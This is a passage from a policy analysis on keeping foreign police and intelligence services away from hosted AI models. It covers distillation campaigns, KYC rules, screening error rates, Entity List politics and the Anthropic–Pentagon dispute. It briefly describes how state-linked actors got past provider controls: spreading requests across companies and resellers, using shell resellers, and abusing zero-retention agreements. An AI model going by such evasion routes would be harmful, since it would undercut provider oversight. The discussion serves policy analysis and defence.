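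SenseTime, on the Entity List since 2019, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic could have verified all its customers without discovering that purchase, although SenseTime also used Claude directly to write the software for its distillation work.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that models built by distillation may not hold up as detection improves. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They say the developers spread their requests over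 several American companies, cloud services and resellers so that no single company sees them all.

The agencies recommend that American developers look for abnormal accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Sharing has already helped with ordinary misuse. A tip from OpenAI about a user who kept returning to its service led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya. Altering answers is riskier, because a wrongly suspected company would get worse answers without knowing it and so couldn't appeal.

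### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

US law has no general rule requiring providers to check who uses a hosted model. The closest attempt came on 29 January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer duties for cloud companies. National Law Review traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump's January 2021 order dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, and President Biden's October 2023 order added the training of large AI models.

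The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme. They would have collected details such as a customer's name, address, payment source and contact information, and verified the identity of foreign customers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models, and that the Commerce Secretary could have prohibited or restricted business with customers from particular countries.

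The proposal would have missed most of the cases in which police used a chatbot. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", which JD Supra explains as renting servers on which customers run their own software and store their own data. Customers who send questions to Claude or ChatGPT use the provider's software instead. The proposal would have covered a police force that rented a server and installed an open-weight model on it, but not one that used a provider's finished model, at least for ordinary questions and answers. Agents are harder to classify, because some now run code for the customer on the provider's machines.

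i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal defined the covered services incoherently and gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" identity check would require. It also argued that Commerce had misunderstood how cloud companies sell. Many sell through other businesses and hold little information about the final customer. That is a fair objection to the burden on a single cloud company, but it is also a description of the problem that the rule was supposed to solve.

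Commerce does not appear to have adopted the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI law, lists it as proposed, not enacted. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty but not for the identity checks.

Know-your-customer duties have since entered export law through the conditions BIS set in January 2026 for selling certain advanced chips to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the Chinese recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Baker McKenzie adds that a recipient that rents out computing power must not transfer model weights trained on those chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. On paper, a Chinese data centre that buys these chips has a more explicit duty to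 know its remote users than an American company that hosts a frontier model.

### Identity, ownership and end use

A check to keep out state security bodies would have to establish who the customer is, who controls it and what the work is for. Providers have made the most progress on identity. Passports and business registration numbers prove that a person or company exists, and requiring them makes it hard to open thousands of false accounts. But they don't show who a person works for. The Bamako consultant could presumably have produced a genuine passport, and so could a police officer who subscribes from home.

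To identify customers such as Hikvision's subsidiaries, a provider needs to know who owns them. It can buy corporate records and trace shareholders, as banks and chip sellers do, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a list of owners in its published verification instructions. Shell companies make ownership harder to trace. Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a company with no obvious link to itself. Ownership records also won't reveal the state ties of many police contractors, which are private firms that work for the state.

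A customer's purpose matters most and is the hardest thing to verify at signup. OpenAI may ask a business about its intended use, but a contractor can truthfully answer "data analysis." A chip seller would have to rely on that answer, while a company that hosts a model can compare it with what the customer later does. A useful check would therefore have to continue after the account opens.

Screening customers only by institution would flag a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In biology, it concluded that software can't reliably infer a user's intentions from highly technical requests, and that the most capable tools should go only to users whose legitimacy it has verified. Surveillance is similarly hard to judge, because a car park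 and a secret police force can use the same system for matching vehicles to owners.

### Ten million accounts and three hundred targets

Any screen of customers' behaviour makes mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when there are so many innocent customers. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 300 of which belong to state security bodies or their contractors, and its screen catches 90% of those 300 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 270 of the 300 and about 10,000 innocent customers, so only 2.6% of the flagged accounts would be real targets.

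A second check can improve the result considerably. If a reviewer examined each flagged account, recognised 90% of the real targets and mistook 1% of the innocent customers for targets, 243 targets and about 100 innocent customers would remain flagged. Screening a smaller group also helps. In a restricted programme with 50,000 members and 30 hidden targets, the original screen alone would flag 27 targets and 50 innocent members.

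| Assumed case | Real targets flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, 10 million accounts | 270 | About 10,000 | 2.6% |
| Same, followed by a review | 243 | About 100 | 71% |
| One screen, 50,000 accounts in a restricted programme | 27 | 50 | 35% |

Reviewing the flagged accounts is affordable. At fifteen minutes each, it would take about 2,600 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. A company that skipped the review and closed every flagged account would save that money but wrongly cut off 10,000 customers. Anthropic's newest general model had hundreds of millions of users in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). At 300 million accounts, the same screen would wrongly flag 300,000.

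The review's assumed accuracy is too high because it depends on the reviewer's mistakes being unrelated to the screen's. Both would look at the same conversations and misjudge the same ones. A researcher who translates leaked Xinjiang police documents uses the same vocabulary as the police, and so does a Uyghur group documenting disappearances. These people would probably be overrepresented among the innocent accounts flagged, and some have good reason not to show a passport.

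On these numbers, checking customers before they join a small programme works better than searching for bad ones among many users. The evidence also suggests that denial would matter more for small programmes, because restricted hacking tools have few users and help attackers most, whereas a general chatbot has many users and mostly helps a police force write better. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, its most restricted model, but the US agencies' advisory describes Moonshot extracting a significant amount of data from Fable, which anyone in a supported country can use.

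### The price of reading requests

A provider that judges customers by their requests has to keep and read those requests. For Fable, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and it acknowledged in its June statement that this carries "real costs" with customers. Some business customers elsewhere have agreements under which a provider keeps nothing. Anthropic names the abuse of such agreements as one way state-linked researchers have escaped its controls, so the same terms that protect a hospital's records also protect a security service.

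Software can do most of the reading, so employees need to read only the conversations it flags. In the ten-million example, they would still read the conversations of 10,000 people who did nothing wrong. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble, and they are entitled to some confidence that employees won't read the answers without a good reason. A provider has a stronger case for reading the conversations of a company that runs thousands of automated requests a day than those of a person typing a few questions, and it could reasonably set different thresholds for the two.

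Identity checks create a separate record. TechRadar reported that users worried about how Anthropic's partner, Persona, would store their documents. Persona holds the ID images, and Anthropic says it won't share them except with its fraud prevention partners or where a valid legal process requires it. The legal exception matters most to users in repressive countries. A dissident in Cairo who has shown a passport can no longer be anonymous to the provider, and a leak or a court order could connect their name with months of questions. A rule meant to protect people from security services would then have created a record those services could use.

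The relayed requests show how much a model's host can learn about people who never chose to use it. While investigating DeepSeek, Anthropic came across working passwords for a Russian government database and the plans of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. It also shares some of what it finds with the authorities. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that its officials' questions to an American model may reach American officials. That would give both police forces and civilian ministries a reason to prefer models that run on their own computers.

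### Models on other companies' computers

Many customers get access to a frontier model through a large cloud company rather than directly from its developer. The cloud company holds the account, the billing details and often the requests, while the developer may see only how much computing the model used. The two companies may also apply different rules about a customer's country and owners. Anthropic found that networks of false accounts spread their traffic over its own service and other companies' clouds, so banning the accounts in one place left the rest working. The Shanghai institute that sought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud may have done so for a similar reason.

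A law could close part of this gap by requiring whichever company holds the account to check the customer and pass warnings to the developer. Including resellers, as the 2024 proposal did, would help, because otherwise each company could truthfully say it had checked its own customer.

When a customer runs the model on its own machines, the provider can't see requests or close the account, and a contract term against surveillance is hard to enforce inside an intelligence service. The Entity List can still keep a listed ministry from getting a private copy of a closed model. But control of the hosted service depends mostly on whether the developer is willing to monitor it.

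## Who would be listed, and would the list survive trade and alliance politics?

If the United States followed its current practice, a list of police and intelligence services barred from frontier models would mostly cover agencies in China, Russia and other countries already at odds with Washington. It would probably leave out the police of American partners with poor human rights records. The list would also be vulnerable to trade politics. Since November 2025, the United States has suspended its main rule restricting listed companies' subsidiaries as part of a trade truce with China.

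### Who is on the list now

The Entity List began in 1997 with four names. Albertson and colleagues counted 3,313 names in 88 countries as of the start of 2026. China had 1,097 of them, a third of the total and slightly more than Russia. The United Arab Emirates followed with 186, Pakistan with 181 and Iran with 103.

A country's rank by number of entries has little to do with repression. Iran has fewer entries than the UAE largely because the United States already bans nearly all trade with Iran, so a listing there adds little. BIS has mostly listed companies in the UAE for passing American goods to other countries, and companies in Pakistan for supplying nuclear and missile programmes. By the end of 2024, BIS had made 111 human rights listings, about 3% of the list.

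Albertson and colleagues find that additions to the list also track tension between the US and Chinese governments. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has averaged 140 a year, with a peak of 308 in 2024. Albertson and colleagues describe the list as a way to press China where sanctions like those on Iran would be too escalatory. In 2020, for example, BIS listed companies that had helped China build on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. The mass detentions in Xinjiang began in 2017, but BIS did not list the region's police until October 2019, during a trade war.

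### Governments outside the arms-embargo group

The legal criteria don't limit the list to adversaries, since the 2023 amendment refers to human rights "throughout the world". The November 2026 rule on rented chips and the 2024 proposal on foreign police are narrower because both rely on the group of countries under American arms embargoes. Governments impose arms embargoes because of wars, coups and hostile regimes, and only sometimes because of how a police force behaves. Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are in the group because of embargoes that date from civil wars. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Mali are outside it.

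| Security body | Documented conduct | In the arms-embargo group? | On an American list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang police | Mass detention and surveillance of Muslim minorities | Yes | Entity List and SDN List |
| Nicaraguan National Police | Serious abuses, by BIS's own finding | Yes | Entity List and SDN List |
| Mali's state intelligence service | Interception system for all three mobile networks, with the warrant check removed | No | No |
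| UAE security services | Hired former American operatives to hack dissidents and journalists | No | No |
| Saudi security services | Arrests over social media posts, some leading to sentences of decades | No | Only one unit, over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi |

The Gulf states are the hardest to list because they are large customers for American AI. In November 2025, Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors each to G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi state company. Commerce has since moved to treat the UAE more like a close ally. Commerce votes on listings alongside State and Defense, which manage the Gulf alliances, and it is hard to imagine a majority voting to list the UAE interior ministry, however strong the evidence.

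In 2021 the Treasury took a middle course by sanctioning the Saudi unit involved in Khashoggi's murder but not the ministries around it. This approach works for freezing bank accounts, but it would work less well for a hosted model, because a ministry with one account could do the work of all its units, including the sanctioned one.

The trusted-country list that Senator Wyden and his colleagues propose would change the default, so the Saudi interior ministry would need a licence until officials openly exempted it.

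### The Affiliates Rule

The history of the Affiliates Rule suggests how a list fares in trade talks. BIS adopted the rule on 30 September 2025, with immediate effect, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries it had not named. The rule restricted any company owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS added stakes together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

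The rule moved much of the work of policing the list from BIS to exporters. According to the law firm Steptoe, BIS modelled the test on the Treasury's and gave exporters an "affirmative duty" to find out who owned their customers. An exporter could break the rule even if it did not know about the listed owner. It had to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and investigate, and if it could not establish the size of a listed company's stake, it had to apply for a licence or find an exception. A temporary licence exempted affiliates in allied and partner countries, and joint ventures with companies based there, for 60 days. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the rule closed loopholes that had undermined national security.

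The Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least 50% owned by listed firms, was suspended after six weeks. In October 2025 China widened its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The new controls included a 50% ownership test of their own. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and both sides paused their measures for a year. The Federal Register (2025) notice suspending the Affiliates Rule contains no finding that the subsidiaries had become safer customers. BIS expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by 245 over the year. Even if all of them concerned China, that is about one application for every 80 of the estimated 20,000 Chinese companies the rule covered.

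The 2025 notice scheduled the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 5 November, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), signed by Kessler, which postponed the return until 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES links the delay to the trade truce in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

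On 9 November China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls to the same date, 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). That day it also gave two more months' relief to American companies on its "unreliable entity list", China's counterpart to the Entity List. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China put eleven American organisations on that list in April 2025, barring them from trade with China and new investment there. Later in November China extended a separate pause, on restrictions affecting minerals such as gallium and germanium, to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

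Because BIS wrote one ownership rule for all listings, the suspension frees the subsidiaries of a missile maker as well as those of a company listed for helping the Xinjiang police. A separate rule for human rights listings would have covered far fewer companies and given China less reason to retaliate.

### Could a human rights list stay out of the bargaining?

Trade talks have delayed US sanctions over Xinjiang before. In June 2020 President Trump told Axios that he had held back Treasury sanctions over the region because he was in the middle of a major trade deal. The Treasury sanctioned the Xinjiang police the following month.

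The closest precedent for a list of security bodies is the Institute of Forensic Science, a police body under China's Ministry of Public Security. BIS listed it in 2020 for complicity in abuses in Xinjiang. In November 2023 the Biden administration removed it for a reason unrelated to human rights, in return for Chinese help against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. The rule that removal requires a unanimous committee vote did not prevent this, because every department on the committee answers to the president.

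The import ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour has held up better. Its list grew from 144 names to 187 in August 2026, during the truce, while BIS went at least eight months without adding anyone to the Entity List. Congress created the forced-labour list by statute and requires officials to keep it up to date, whereas BIS can choose whether to add names to the Entity List. This is only one comparison, and the lists differ in other ways, including which agency runs them, but it suggests that a legal duty protects a list better than a promise by officials. Congress could also require officials to keep a list of state security bodies up to date, and allow removals only after officials certify that the abuses have stopped. It would be harder to stop an administration from finding no new names to add.

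The European Union has also kept a human rights listing in place despite retaliation. In March 2021 it sanctioned four Xinjiang officials and the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, in coordination with the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. China sanctioned members of the European Parliament the same day, and the Parliament then froze its work on an investment treaty with China. China lifted its sanctions on the parliamentarians in 2025, although the EU had not withdrawn its own.

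There is still a good case for flexibility. Fentanyl and similar drugs were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year when the forensic institute came off the list, and the listing had probably done little for anyone in Xinjiang. Listed organisations have no reason to change if they can never be removed, and BIS used the prospect of removal to obtain Sandvine's reforms. Flexibility also matters when a government falls. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in Syria in December 2024, the United States ended its Syria sanctions programme within seven months. A statute that froze the list might have kept a new government's police under restrictions imposed because of their predecessors' conduct.

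These arguments support removing a body whose conduct or government has changed. They support the fentanyl deal only if a large enough benefit elsewhere can justify dropping a listing while the abuses behind it continue. Many people would accept that for one forensic laboratory, but it is harder to accept for the Affiliates Rule, which the United States gave up to get China to lift trade restrictions it had imposed only weeks before.

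A ban on providing hosted models to police might be easier to keep than the Affiliates Rule, because neither side would make much money from lifting it. Chinese police tenders already exclude American models, and providers already refuse Chinese customers. In the Gulf, the money at stake would discourage listing anyone in the first place.

### American agencies and the same tools

Critics of such a list can point out that American agencies buy similar tools. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court brief filed in March by two civil liberties groups, collects examples. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought location data from smartphones in the United States for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. The military also bought data gathered through popular Muslim prayer and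 dating apps. The FBI and two other agencies bought a platform that monitors social media, maps a person's contacts and estimates the emotions in their posts.

Some US government programmes resemble the plans that Chinese security users asked ChatGPT to help with, such as the one for flagging Uyghur travellers. US Customs and Border Protection has a programme that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. The State Department uses AI to review social media posts for alleged sympathy with terrorists.

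The comparison fails on what happens after someone is flagged. The Xinjiang police detained most of the people their platform flagged, and those people had no court to appeal to. An American driver can sue, and reporters can expose the programme. ACLU and CDT reply that the legal protection is weaker than it looks, because no federal statute stops an agency from buying data that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company.

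The objection therefore doesn't show that listing the Xinjiang police was wrong, but it should affect how officials write the criteria. A test based on tools, such as buying AI to monitor social media, would cover the FBI and many European police forces as well as the police in Kashgar. A test based on conduct, such as detaining people for their religion or jailing them for criticism, would distinguish between them. BIS's 2019 finding combined the two. If officials kept only the part about surveillance, other governments could fairly call the list hypocritical and would have a reason not to join.

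### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the same question came up inside the United States, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over domestic surveillance. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* says the Pentagon asked in January for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

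Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine these into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei said that Anthropic's contracts had never covered the two uses and that, to its knowledge, excluding them had not slowed the military's adoption of its models.

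Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in the mass surveillance of Americans that Anthropic feared, and called it illegal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that surveillance laws had already been through the democratic process, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and told DefenseScoop that suppliers would not set the Pentagon's rules. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump, supported the government in court, arguing that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

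The Pentagon and Anthropic meant different things by illegal surveillance. The Pentagon could promise to obey the law and still buy location records in bulk, because it considers such purchases legal. Anthropic wanted a contract term that would restrict surveillance even where the law allowed it. The government's worry was also reasonable, because an army that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier will not cut it off during an operation.

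On 4 March the Pentagon formally told Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic maintained that the designation covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

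In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry about overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case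 Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

The ruling concerns military purchasing, so it does not stop a provider from refusing a foreign police force. But it makes refusal riskier for companies that depend on government business, and refusals by providers are currently the main barrier between most foreign security bodies and a hosted model. It also gives foreign governments an easy reply when Washington asks their companies to turn away police customers. They will notice that the exclusion Anthropic fought for protects people in the United States, while Amodei's statement supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

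### A named list or a blocked country

The main alternative to naming security bodies is to block their whole country, as providers do with China, Russia and Iran. The two methods shut out very different people:

| Would-be user | Named list | Country-wide block |
|---|---|---|
| Police bureau under its own name | Loses access | Loses access |
| Officer using a false foreign account | Often gets through | Often gets through |
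| Police contractor that nobody has listed | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Dissident or journalist | Keeps access | Loses access, or must evade the block |
| University researcher | Keeps access, unless the university is listed | Loses access |
| Hospital | Keeps access, unless a listed ministry runs it | Loses access |

China has roughly two million police officers and 1.4 billion people, so a country-wide block excludes about 700 people for every officer. An officer with an official budget can buy access through a reseller with little risk if discovered, while a dissident who does the same may be breaking local law.

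The United States has already had to ease sanctions that cut Iranians off from American online services. In 2019 GitHub, an American site where programmers share code, restricted Iranian users to comply with sanctions. It restored their access in 2021 after obtaining a Treasury licence. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, the Treasury expanded the range of internet services that American companies may offer Iranians, so that protesters could communicate despite government censorship.

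A country-wide block is much easier to run than a named list, and it also covers unlisted contractors. That matters in China, where thousands of private firms do police work. A named list is more useful in countries that AI providers serve, such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Mali, because it can exclude the intelligence service without excluding the universities. But Washington has been least willing to name the security bodies of those countries.

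A provider could block a country but make exceptions for vetted hospitals, universities and news organisations. Dissidents would benefit least from these exceptions because they have good reason not to identify themselves.

### How a listed body can appeal

BIS estimated in a November 2026 notice that a listed entity needs about 15 hours to prepare a request for removal. The End-User Review Committee's decision on the request is final within the agency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a listed company can argue in court only that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Changji Esquel made the first argument and lost. Albertson and colleagues describe removals as rare and often the result of clerical errors.

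Anthropic, by contrast, had an oral hearing in the appeals court within eleven weeks of its designation and a judgment within seven months. A foreign police force has a weaker claim to prompt court review than an American company, but mistakes also harm others. A ban on services could reach a hospital run by an interior ministry, or a company with a name similar to a contractor's, and neither could easily rebut the single sentence of accusation that BIS publishes.

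BIS could make the procedure fairer without holding trials. It could publish the conduct behind each entry, except details that would expose its sources, and state what the listed body must do to be removed. It could review each entry every two years, answer requests by a deadline, and quickly exempt hospitals and ambulance services. These steps would also make the list harder to trade away, because an official who removed a police force would have to explain which published finding no longer held.

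### What allies could add

If only the United States bars a security agency from using its AI models, the agency can turn to a provider in another country. When American suppliers dropped listed Chinese firms, sales rose at companies in allied countries. During the Cold War, the United States coordinated export controls with its allies through a committee called COCOM, but those controls covered goods and destinations. Agreeing on which customers to bar is harder because each government has to accept the others' judgements about particular police forces.

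In 2023 the United States and about two dozen other governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct that commits them to consider human rights in export licensing, but the code creates no common list. The EU's sanctions on the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps police forbid making funds or "economic resources" available to them, and it is unclear whether this covers answers from a hosted model. A common list that expressly covered services would stop a barred police force from replacing an American provider with a French one such as Mistral. It would also bind the European cloud companies that resell American models.

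The criteria could cover some US allies. Hungary's interior ministry bought NSO Group's Pegasus, and Hungarian journalists were among its targets. A conduct test that exempted EU members would repeat the American inconsistency.

Even if every US ally adopted the list, Chinese developers would still sell hosted models abroad and publish many of the best open-weight ones. A Malian intelligence officer refused by every Western provider could open an account with Alibaba or download one of its models. Allied participation would therefore matter mainly for the restricted hacking tools, which only a few companies offer and no open-weight model yet matches.
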